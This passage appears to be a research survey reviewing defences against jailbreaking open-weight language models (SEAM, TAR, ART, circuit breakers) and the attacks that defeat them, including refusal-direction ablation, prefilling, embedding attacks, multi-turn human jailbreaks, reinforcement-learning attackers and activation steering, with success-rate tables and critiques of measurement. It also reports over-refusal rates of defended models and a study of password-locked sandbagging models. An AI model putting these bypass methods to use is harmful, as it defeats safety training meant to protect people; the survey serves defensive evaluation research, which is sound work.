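Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make fine-tuning a model on harmful answers also worsen its ordinary answers. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on harmful answers moves the weights by −ηg_a, where η is the step size. This changes the loss on ordinary answers by about −η(g_a·g_b), so ordinary answers get worse if the two gradients point in opposing directions.

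Suppose both gradients have length 2, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, and η is 0.1. One step lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.4 and raises the loss on ordinary answers by about 0.2. SEAM trains the model to have such gradients by minimising

L = L_ul + λ₁·L_up + λ₂·cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine term pushes the gradients apart. L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_up trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests, which was also needed to keep the model useful.

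Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM-defended Llama-2 7B on 1,000 harmful examples at several intensities. Under the strongest attack, its average score on four tests of general ability fell from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to chance on some of them. Under weaker attacks, it kept more of its ability but gave few harmful answers. The defence and the attack both used examples from the BeaverTails dataset, although the defence also worked when the attack used categories of harm that were absent from SEAM's training.

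The damage occurs only if the attacker follows g_a. Ablation edits the weights using a difference between averages, and prefilling does not change them at all, so there is no reason to expect either attack to trigger the collapse.

### Ablation and prefilling against both defences

Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM on a dataset other than BeaverTails. Their ablation attack removes the refusal direction from what a single layer writes to the residual stream, whereas the standard attack edits every layer. They tried three strengths on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B, for 96 configurations in total, and counted a request as answered if any configuration produced a harmful answer. Some strengths subtract more than the whole component along the refusal direction, which reverses its sign. For prefilling, they used the same agreeable opening every time.

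The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1 8B, as judged by a classifier from HarmBench.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
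| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation, which raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 1% to 93%, four points below the rate for the undefended model. The SEAM model also remained capable after the attack. When Kuo and colleagues applied a single edit to all requests, its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, whereas strong fine-tuning had caused a collapse in the original experiments.

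Prefilling had little effect at this size but a larger one on smaller models. On BeaverTails, it raised the success rate against SEAM from 3% to 20% on the 3B Llama model and from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model, where ablation reached only 16%. Combining the attacks could be far more effective than using either alone. On the 3B SEAM model, ablation succeeded 41% of the time and the combination succeeded 80% of the time. Prefilling did not help against the smaller TAR models from the Llama family.

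The low success rates at 8B may be due more to the opening used than to the models. Xie and colleagues' prefilling attack succeeded on 86.8% of requests against the closely related Llama-3 8B, undefended, while Kuo and colleagues' attack succeeded on at most 20%. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised opening could do better. Another version of their paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026), concludes that such defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment. The 8B results hardly support this conclusion, because supplying the first few tokens of the response rarely worked.

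### The effect of counting the best of 96 tries

Ablation was tried 96 times on each request and prefilling once, so the table exaggerates the difference between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens such comparisons to judging one treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. It discusses a published result in which varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, with 392 responses per request to choose from, while optimised suffixes succeeded on 31%, with one response per request.

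Chouldechova and colleagues study prompts rather than weight edits. Like Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, they found that repeating a harmful request can succeed even without a jailbreak. When they made Llama-2 7B's answers more random, 83% of plain harmful requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries.

Kuo and colleagues also measured how well ablation works with fewer tries. They picked configurations either at random or by their success on a separate set of requests. The table gives success rates for the 8B models.

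| Defence and requests | 1 random | 5 random | 20 random | 1 selected | 5 selected | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 16% | 39% | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 16% | 49% | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 22% | 56% | 8% | 90% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 12% | 19% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 35% | 52% | 30% | 47% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 30% | 52% | 66% | 40% | 56% | 77% |

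A single random configuration is a weak attack, and on BeaverTails it did no better against TAR than no attack. But an attacker can first test configurations on a few requests. One edit selected this way broke SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, so repeated tries don't fully explain SEAM's failure on those benchmarks. On HarmBench, the best-ranked edit succeeded only 8% of the time, but the next four raised the total to 90%. Kuo and colleagues do not explain the jump.

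The random columns also show whether extra tries succeed on new requests. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, five tries would succeed on 23% of requests and 20 tries on 64%. The rates for SEAM on HarmBench, 22% and 56%, are close to these, so different edits evidently succeeded on different requests. For TAR on BeaverTails, the rates were only 12% and 19%. Most of the successes came from the same few requests, many of which probably got harmful answers without any attack.

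Whether it is fair to allow 96 tries depends on what the attacker wants. Someone with the weights can easily run every configuration on one request and read the results. Picking out the useful answer is easy if the attacker wants an insulting message, but much harder if they want technical instructions they can't check.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to wrongly count a request as broken. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, would count 62% of requests as broken after 96 tries, even if every response was harmless. Only 26% of BeaverTails requests counted as broken in total, so the judge's error rate on the TAR model's responses must have been lower than 1% or its errors concentrated on a few requests.

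### Conflicting figures for TAR

The two tables give different rates for TAR with all 96 configurations. Its HarmBench rate is 33% in the first and 77% in the second, and its AdvBench rate is 62% in one and 68% in the other. The BeaverTails figures match. Kuo and colleagues describe both tables as reporting the same full search, so the other figures should match too.

The 33% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the second table, where five random configurations succeeded on 52% of HarmBench requests, because a search that includes those five cannot do worse. TAR's rate without any attack was 29%, so 33% would mean that ablation had almost no effect, while 77% would mean that the defence failed on most requests.

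TAR's good result on BeaverTails is also fragile. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a held-out set of BeaverTails requests. Ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% of the time against the undefended model. TAR therefore lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, compared with 59 in the main experiment, a difference the paper doesn't discuss.

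Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resists ablation better than SEAM because the TAR model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations at one layer. Damage to the model could also explain some of the resistance, since the TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. A less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge recognises as harmful. Kuo and colleagues report no separate measure of how coherent or useful the answers to harmful requests were.

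### Abliteration-resistant tuning

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates ablation during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. The program computes a refusal direction at every layer, tries removing each one, and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then minimises

L = −γ₁·log(C(θ′, harmful answers) + ε) + γ₂·C(θ, refusals)

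where θ stands for the model's weights, θ′ for the ablated weights, C for the loss on the given answers, and ε for a small constant. γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two terms. The first term makes harmful answers unlikely after ablation, and the second preserves refusal in the unedited model. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the edited model to refuse, but ART leaves open what it should write in place of a harmful answer. A low success rate could therefore mean evasive or broken text.

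Kuo and colleagues first tried ART on Gemma-3 1B, both alone and on top of SEAM and TAR. The table gives success rates on BeaverTails before and after adding ART.

| Starting model | Prefilling | Ablation | Both | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% | 0.0% → 11.0% |
| SEAM | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% | 3.0% → 9.0% |
| TAR | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% | 13.5% → 5.0% |

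The paper's abstract reports a gain of 10 to 20 points, but the reductions in this table range from 3 to 44. ART did best against ablation when added to the undefended model, but the resulting model refused 11% of harmless requests. The combined attack still succeeded against that model two times out of three.

They also tested harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1 8B, using 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from a harmless sentiment-classification dataset. These results come from the experiment with the different judge.

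| Defence | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone lowered the success rate of ablation by 34 percentage points but did not protect against fine-tuning, so robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. Only TAR combined with ART substantially reduced both success rates, and even then ablation succeeded on two thirds of requests.

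In Kuo and colleagues' tests, SEAM barely reduced the success of fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM-trained model on harmless data mixed with harmful examples, its harmfulness score stayed below 10%. The two experiments used different base models, measures of harm and attack settings. The training data may also matter, because Wang and colleagues had trained SEAM on the dataset that supplied the attack's harmful examples. Kuo and colleagues' version may be weaker than the original, in which case their ablation results may understate how well SEAM works against that attack.

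ART's tests cover ablation, one prefilled opening, the two combined, and fine-tuning, but not activation steering, jailbreak prompts or automated ablation search. The ablation test also favours ART because it closely resembles the edit that ART simulates during training. When Brugere and colleagues re-tested ART on Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the harm score from 0.801 to 0.160 under plain ablation but raised it from 0.101 to 0.302 under prefilling.

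## Circuit breakers under attacks stronger than the original tests

Several of the defences described so far failed under an attack that their developers had not tested. Circuit breakers were tested unusually widely from the start. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3 8B against nine attacks, including prefilling and activation steering, and none succeeded on more than 10% of requests. Within 16 months, other researchers had reached success rates of 52% to 100% with stronger attacks of broadly the same kinds.

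### How circuit breakers work

A refusal-trained model can still write a harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues try to prevent the model from writing the answer at all, whatever prompt or edit the attacker uses. Their main method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text differ from those it had before.

The training program compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. For a text x, let h₀(x) be the activations in the frozen copy and h(x) those in the model being trained. The training minimises

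L = c_s·max(0, cos(h(x_s), h₀(x_s))) + c_r·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖

where x_s is harmful text and x_r is text that the model should handle as before. The first term is the cosine similarity between the new and old activations on harmful text, and it reaches zero when the two are at right angles. The second term is the distance between the new and old activations on the other text. At the start of training only the first term counts. Its weight c_s then falls while c_r rises, until the two are equal.

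Suppose the original activations on a harmful passage are (5, 0). If training moves them to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.8, and the first term still drives them further from their original direction. At (0, 5) the cosine is zero and the term has no further effect. Moving them to (−5, 0) would not lower the term, because the formula treats negative cosines as zero. The term also doesn't depend on the length of the new activations on harmful text, which in practice often grows a great deal.

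The harmful training text consists of requests and answers written by a model without safety training. Zou and colleagues delete the request from some examples because a model with effective refusals would otherwise rarely reach the internal state they want to change. The other training text includes ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, refusals, so that the model keeps refusing as usual. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

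A model trained with circuit breakers normally refuses a harmful request, and if an attack suppresses the refusal, the model tends to drift into gibberish as it starts on the harmful content. The training loss doesn't involve the refusal direction, which may be why standard ablation succeeded only 1.1% of the time in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. However, repeatedly re-estimating the direction raised the success rate to 75%, and Brugere and colleagues describe another multi-direction attack that breaks the defence.

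### The original tests

Zou and colleagues used harmful requests from HarmBench, scored the answers with the benchmark's classifier and checked the scores by hand. The table gives attack success rates before and after the training. The embedding attack optimises the model's input vectors directly instead of searching for words.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
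| Human-written prompts | 8.3% → 0.0% | 77.4% → 6.8% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 3.7% → 0.0% | 93.4% → 0.0% |
| Prompts found on another model (TAP-T) | 17.4% → 2.1% | 85.8% → 17.5% |
| Model-written (PAIR) | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Translation | 19.3% → 3.5% | 34.1% → 7.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
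| Activation steering | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |

The defence did little harm to ordinary use. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and it refused 6.2% of 500 harmless requests from real conversations, up from 2.2%. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. The embedding attack scored 7.9% against Cygnet, and every other attack in the table scored 0.0%.

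These results are much broader than those for most defences in the preceding sections, few of which were tested against activation steering. But a long list of attacks can still be easy to withstand. Human-written prompts and genetic search barely worked on the original Llama-3, so their failure against the defended version is weak evidence that the defence works. The prefilling attack used one generic kind of opening, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that openings written for the specific request can be more effective. The steering attack used one fixed strength for each base model, whereas a real attacker could try many.

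Suffix search and the embedding attack do adapt to the target model, because both use its gradients. However, they optimise the input to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Circuit breakers allow that beginning and disrupt what comes after it, so these attacks were optimising for something the defence isn't designed to prevent.

Zou and colleagues call their method attack-agnostic because it trains on harmful text and uses no examples of attacks. The protection still depends on which harmful text they choose. When they trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model resisted requests from its own category well but was less resistant to requests from the others, especially if it was trained on a narrow category such as cybercrime. An attacker might therefore succeed by getting harmful content in a form unlike the training text.

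### The embedding attack repeated

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) published the first re-test, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, within about a month. They were suspicious of the embedding results because an attacker who can change a model's input vectors without limit should nearly always succeed. They reran the attack on the two models Zou and colleagues had released, using the same evaluation script.

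Schwinn and Geisler changed how the search starts and proceeds, which raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral without extra computation. They then sampled 20 responses per request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. With this method, the success rate was 100% on both models.

The rise to more than 50% shows that the original search was poor, because only the search had changed. The rest of the rise comes from counting the best of 20 responses, which makes any attack look stronger. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of the successes by hand and found one response that the judge had wrongly counted as a success, though other responses to the same request had succeeded.

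The same attack also succeeded on 100% of requests against three models without circuit breakers, so the re-test did not reveal a weakness specific to this defence. Circuit breakers had seemed to block most embedding attacks, but they gave no measurable protection against this stronger one.

### Human attackers in longer conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers at Scale AI attacked four defended models through a chat window. The testers could not see the models' internals or prefill answers, but they could continue a conversation for as many turns as they liked. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes per person. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o approved it.

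For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. The table also includes DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse at later points in its answer, and the targeted latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues. The automated result for Cygnet comes from the original tests, because its developers had not released the weights.

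| Defence on Llama-3 8B | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The automated results agree well with the original ones. Suffixes succeeded against circuit breakers 2.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% in Zou and colleagues' tests, and model-written prompts succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 7.5%. The original figures for these attacks were therefore accurate, but they were a poor guide to what a person could do in half an hour.

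Automated attacks also poorly predicted how the defenses would rank against people. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training looked almost equally strong under automated attack but differed by 24 points against people. Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers on every automated attack, but people broke it more often. The exact gaps are uncertain because the testers varied in skill and Cygnet ran on its developer's own service, but they are too large to come from the choice of requests alone.

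The paper's abstract reports human attack success rates above 70% against defences with single-digit automated rates, but the human rate against circuit breakers was 51.7%. That figure is probably a little low, because GPT-4o rejected 11.6% of the successes against circuit breakers that human reviewers had approved. Without this last filter, the rate would have been about 58%.

In Li and colleagues' study, human testers could use many turns but automated attacks had only one. Since 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one turn, the study cannot separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations. Li and colleagues also did not have the testers attack an undefended Llama-3, so the study does not show how much circuit breakers slowed the testers down.

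Some testers complained in a survey that one sensitive word could turn the model's answers into gibberish for the rest of the conversation, even when the question was harmless. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that testing single harmless requests may understate how much the defence degrades the model's answers in longer conversations.

### The case for adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, including circuit breakers. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero.

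Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack circuit breakers. A second language model writes a prompt, receives the defended model's answer and a score for it, and tries again, up to five times. Training then makes this second model more likely to write prompts in the ways that were more successful. The attacker needs no access to the defended model's weights. This attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests, whereas the best prompt attack in the original tests had reached 7.5% on Llama-3 and 23.3% on Mistral. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the successes did not merely exploit the scoring.

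The newer attack was allowed 160 attempts per request (32 sessions of five), so repetition alone may account for part of the difference between 100% and the original rates. But the older attacks also required a lot of computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard suffix search evaluates the target model 256,000 times to find one suffix. That search tries to make an agreeable opening more likely, while the newer attack is scored on the complete answer.

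Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, and say these defences fail because they overfit. That explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text, not attack prompts. A better guess is that the adaptive attacker found ways to elicit harmful answers whose activations the training had not covered, but neither paper tests this.

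Once a developer publishes a defence, an attacker can study it for as long as necessary, so computer security has long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works. A test with a fixed set of prompts measures only whether the defence stops attacks written for other models. Developers can also tune a defence until it passes such a test, as Zou and colleagues partly did when they chose their training settings using fixed attacks from HarmBench's validation set.

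Tests of MELON, one of the other 11 defences, directly measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. MELON protects against prompt injections in material that the model reads. It runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time when given its design.

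An adaptive test that fails to break a defence does not prove that the defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues found their automated methods less reliable than people. On a selected set of prompt-injection tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 participants in a public competition together solved every task. Circuit breakers were not part of that competition.

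### Cost, access and layers of defence

Defenders can answer that these attacks take too much compute, that they assume too much access, or that nobody should rely on circuit breakers alone. Zou and colleagues made versions of the last two arguments before the re-tests appeared, and some of the researchers who broke the defence partly accept all three.

The objection that attackers would need unrealistic access applies only to the embedding attack, since the human testers and the reinforcement-learning attacker needed only the model's answers. Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models. But anyone who can ablate a refusal direction can also change input vectors, so for an openly released model the attack is as realistic as ablation.

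A better argument for the defence is that human testing costs far more than automated attacks, and the defence withstood it on about half of the requests. A provider that limits the number of attempts or closes suspicious accounts could make 160 tries per request impractical. But Li and colleagues point out that a real attacker usually wants a few specific answers and can spend more than 30 minutes on them. Nasr and colleagues think that a defence should not count as secure if a day of computing on a cluster can break it. That standard is appropriate for claims of robustness, but rather strict for a defence meant to discourage casual misuse.

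Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a model's activations as it answers and stop the answer if they detect harmful content. Across five tests on Llama-3, the average attack success rate was 6.8% with the better classifier, 3.1% with circuit breakers and 32.6% for the original model. They suggest using the classifier and circuit breakers together, but note that the attacker in these tests did not know about the classifier.

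Cygnet's chat service had a second layer of this sort, which ended the conversation when the circuit breaker triggered. Li and colleagues used an interface without that cut-off, so they could count how many successful attacks it would have prevented. Human attackers succeeded on 77.5% of requests overall and on 70.4% before the circuit breaker triggered, so the cut-off would have lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several filters, though they granted that filters are inexpensive and block unsophisticated attacks. None of these extra layers protects a released model, because whoever runs it can leave them out.

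### Tests from 2026

More recent work has mostly moved to other defences, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests circuit breakers on a different problem. Its models show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and the attacker tries to recover the ability without the password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in a model with only the password lock. When the researchers added circuit breakers, the same edit recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

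On a circuit-broken model released by another group, the edit recovered 97% by the raw score, but the model's text was much less coherent than that of the models with only a password lock. The defence can evidently be strong against a fixed edit, but its strength depends on who trained the model. The researchers claim only this, and they note that embedding attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers.

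In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) observe that circuit breakers have had little testing on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They study two newer defences on five such models. Both train a model to treat a disguised request like its plain version. Output-level training matches the model's responses to the two versions, and activation-level training matches its activations just before the response begins.

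Their results show how a fixed test can make the weaker defence look stronger. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after output-level training and 29.6% after activation-level training. When they trained an attacker against each defended model on a different benchmark, the order reversed: attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time after output-level training and 37.0% after activation-level training. The change of benchmark may explain some of the reversal, but output-level training also did better against fixed attacks on the second benchmark.

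In jailbreak tests, the trained adaptive attacker succeeded on nearly 100% of requests on every undefended model, but on almost none on three of the five models with activation-level training. A larger budget or human attackers might do better, so this does not yet show that the newer defence is stronger than circuit breakers. Shah and colleagues also found a weakness in the newer defence that no prompt attack would reveal. Much of the protection depends on a single direction in the activations, and subtracting it made the defended model comply again.

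## Activation steering as a test of safety training

Researchers have tested few of the defences described so far against activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations. Four studies from 2026 show how safety-trained models respond to steering, but their aim was to learn how refusal works or to change some other behaviour, not to test a defence against ablation.

### Three training methods under steering

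Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B with supervised fine-tuning, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning or preference optimisation. The first two methods used 16,000 harmless requests and 4,000 from BeaverTails. Preference optimisation needs a rejected answer for every request, so it used a different, smaller set of 11,179 prompts. The table gives the success rate of 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

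| Model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

Preference optimisation did best on all three models, and also on the StrongREJECT prompts. According to a summary in the paper's appendix, reasoning-augmented training produced the strongest reduction, but the paper's figures contradict this in all six comparisons.

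The researchers then steered the Gemma and Qwen models towards refusal on 250 of the WildJailbreak prompts, using each model's own refusal direction. They steered five layers at a time, choosing either "recognition" or "execution" layers. Recognition layers are those where the average activations for harmful and harmless requests are furthest apart, relative to the size of the activations. Execution layers are those where swapping in activations from a harmless request most changes the model's tendency to refuse. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering tested, and includes accuracy on 200 MMLU questions as a check on general ability.

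| Model and training | Recognition layers, jailbreak success | Recognition layers, MMLU | Execution layers, jailbreak success | Execution layers, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, supervised | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
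| Qwen, preference optimisation | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

In the other two models, the two kinds of layer were largely the same, so each model has a single result. Jailbreak success fell from 3.2% to 2.8% in Gemma trained with preference optimisation, and from 32.4% to 30.8% in Qwen trained with reasoning-augmented training.

The ranking under steering differs from the ranking under jailbreak prompts, and it also varies across base models. Reasoning-augmented training produced the version of Gemma most responsive to steering, but the least responsive version of Qwen. Gemma with preference optimisation hardly responded, but its success rate was already too low to fall much further.

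These results also measure how easily a developer can strengthen refusal, whereas an attacker wants to weaken it. Nguyen and colleagues steered away from refusal in only two models, hoping to reduce over-refusal. In Gemma with preference optimisation, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while jailbreak success rose from 3.2% to 4.0%, a difference of two prompts. In Qwen with supervised fine-tuning, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, while jailbreak success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

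Each training method was tested on a different base model, so these two tests don't show which method resists steering better. The tests were also mild. MMLU accuracy had not dropped in either model at the strongest setting, so an attacker could have steered more strongly.

### Strength, layer and coherence

The same nominal steering strength can have very different effects on different models. Gemma's MMLU accuracy was unchanged at a strength of 20, but a strength of 10 reduced Llama's from about 30% to between 0% and 4%, depending on the training method. Guessing would give 25%, so the steered Llama had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

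Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama's representations of safety and knowledge overlap while Gemma's are separate. A simpler explanation is that the added vector was much larger relative to Llama's activations than to Gemma's. Their method doesn't scale the strength up for models with larger activations, so the same strength could disrupt one model much more than another. A fairer comparison would set the strength as a fraction of each model's typical activation size, or raise it in each model until general ability starts to decline.

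The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering at recognition layers is consistently more effective, but Qwen with preference optimisation is an exception. In that model, steering at execution layers lowered jailbreak success by 10.4 points, compared with 8.8 at recognition layers, without the loss of general knowledge. A test at only one set of layers could therefore miss the most damaging edit.

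Loss of coherence can make a model look safer than it is. In Qwen with supervised fine-tuning, steering at recognition layers cut jailbreak success to 5.6%, but it also halved MMLU accuracy. A judge that checks for harmful content will label meaningless text safe, so some of that reduction may come from incoherent answers. Steering at execution layers produced a smaller but more credible reduction, because accuracy stayed the same.

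The researchers also steered single attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information between tokens. In Llama with supervised fine-tuning, this made the model repeat one word endlessly. A content judge would rate that output safe, and a keyword matcher might count it as a refusal. In Gemma with supervised fine-tuning, steering one head barely changed jailbreak success. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that other heads compensated for the edit. In Gemma with preference optimisation, steering one head was meant to reduce over-refusal but slightly increased it.

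Many of the smaller differences in these results, such as those of a few points, could be noise because every steering result comes from a single run. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered. A steering strength of zero should leave a model unchanged, yet at that strength Qwen with preference optimisation scored 49.5% on MMLU in one set of runs and 57.0% in the other.

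### The claim that no method has all three desired properties

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe models should have three properties. Refusal should not depend on a few components, steering towards safety should leave general ability intact, and developers should be able to correct refusal through small, local edits. They report that no training method they studied achieved all three, and call this a trilemma in which improving one property weakens another.

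There is little evidence for a trade-off. The researchers tried single-head edits on three models and the edits failed on all of them, but none of those models had reasoning-augmented training. They criticise that method partly for its longer answers, which are a drawback, but answer length isn't one of the three properties. They also say preference optimisation fails the second property because Gemma refused too many harmless requests, but Gemma passed by their own definition because its MMLU accuracy stayed stable under steering.

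The first and third properties also conflict almost by definition, since a small edit is unlikely to change a behaviour that many components produce. The third property may not even be desirable in an openly released model, because if a developer can correct refusal with a small edit, an attacker can probably remove it the same way.

### Steering for ordinary purposes

Developers can use steering to improve a model, for example by making it refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) applied five steering methods to four chat models to test whether such steering weakens safety. In the experiments below, each method also used examples or constraints meant to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

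They then sent the steered models 100 plain harmful requests, and the same requests combined with 25 existing jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard 2 rated safe before steering, and the range of changes in that share across the five methods.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, before | Change | With jailbreak prompts, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 points | 55% | −30 to −19 points |
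| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 points | 60% | −18 to −5 points |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 points | 92% | −15 to −8 points |
| Gemma-2 2B | 92% | +4 points | 60% | −16 to −10 points |

Goyal and Daumé report that steering reduced Llama-3.1 8B's jailbreak robustness by 35% to 55% in relative terms. The share of jailbreak prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 45% before steering to between 64% and 75% after it. For most methods, testing with plain harmful requests would have shown little or no change.

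The earlier numerical example helps explain the difference. The model refuses when the coordinate along the refusal direction is above 1, and plain harmful requests lie at 3. Suppose adding a jailbreak prompt lowers a request's coordinate only to 1.5, so the model still refuses. Steering by −1 then moves the plain request to 2, where the model still refuses it, and the request with the jailbreak prompt to 0.5, where the model answers it. Goyal and Daumé's data fit this explanation. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with jailbreak prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did.

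One of the five methods makes its vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusal before removing it from the activations. Llama-3.1 8B still lost 25 points under jailbreak prompts with this method. Qwen lost the least, 5 points, with a method that also lowered its MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and made its text much less fluent, so the model may have seemed robust only because the edit had damaged it.

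In these tests the provider steers the model and the attacker only writes prompts, so even a hosted model could be affected. The prompts were not adapted to the steered models, so an attacker who adapted them might do better. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar effect from vectors that only make a model more compliant or make it write in JSON. Steering made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely, and prefilling exploits the same reliance on a response's first words.

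### Overlap with the refusal direction

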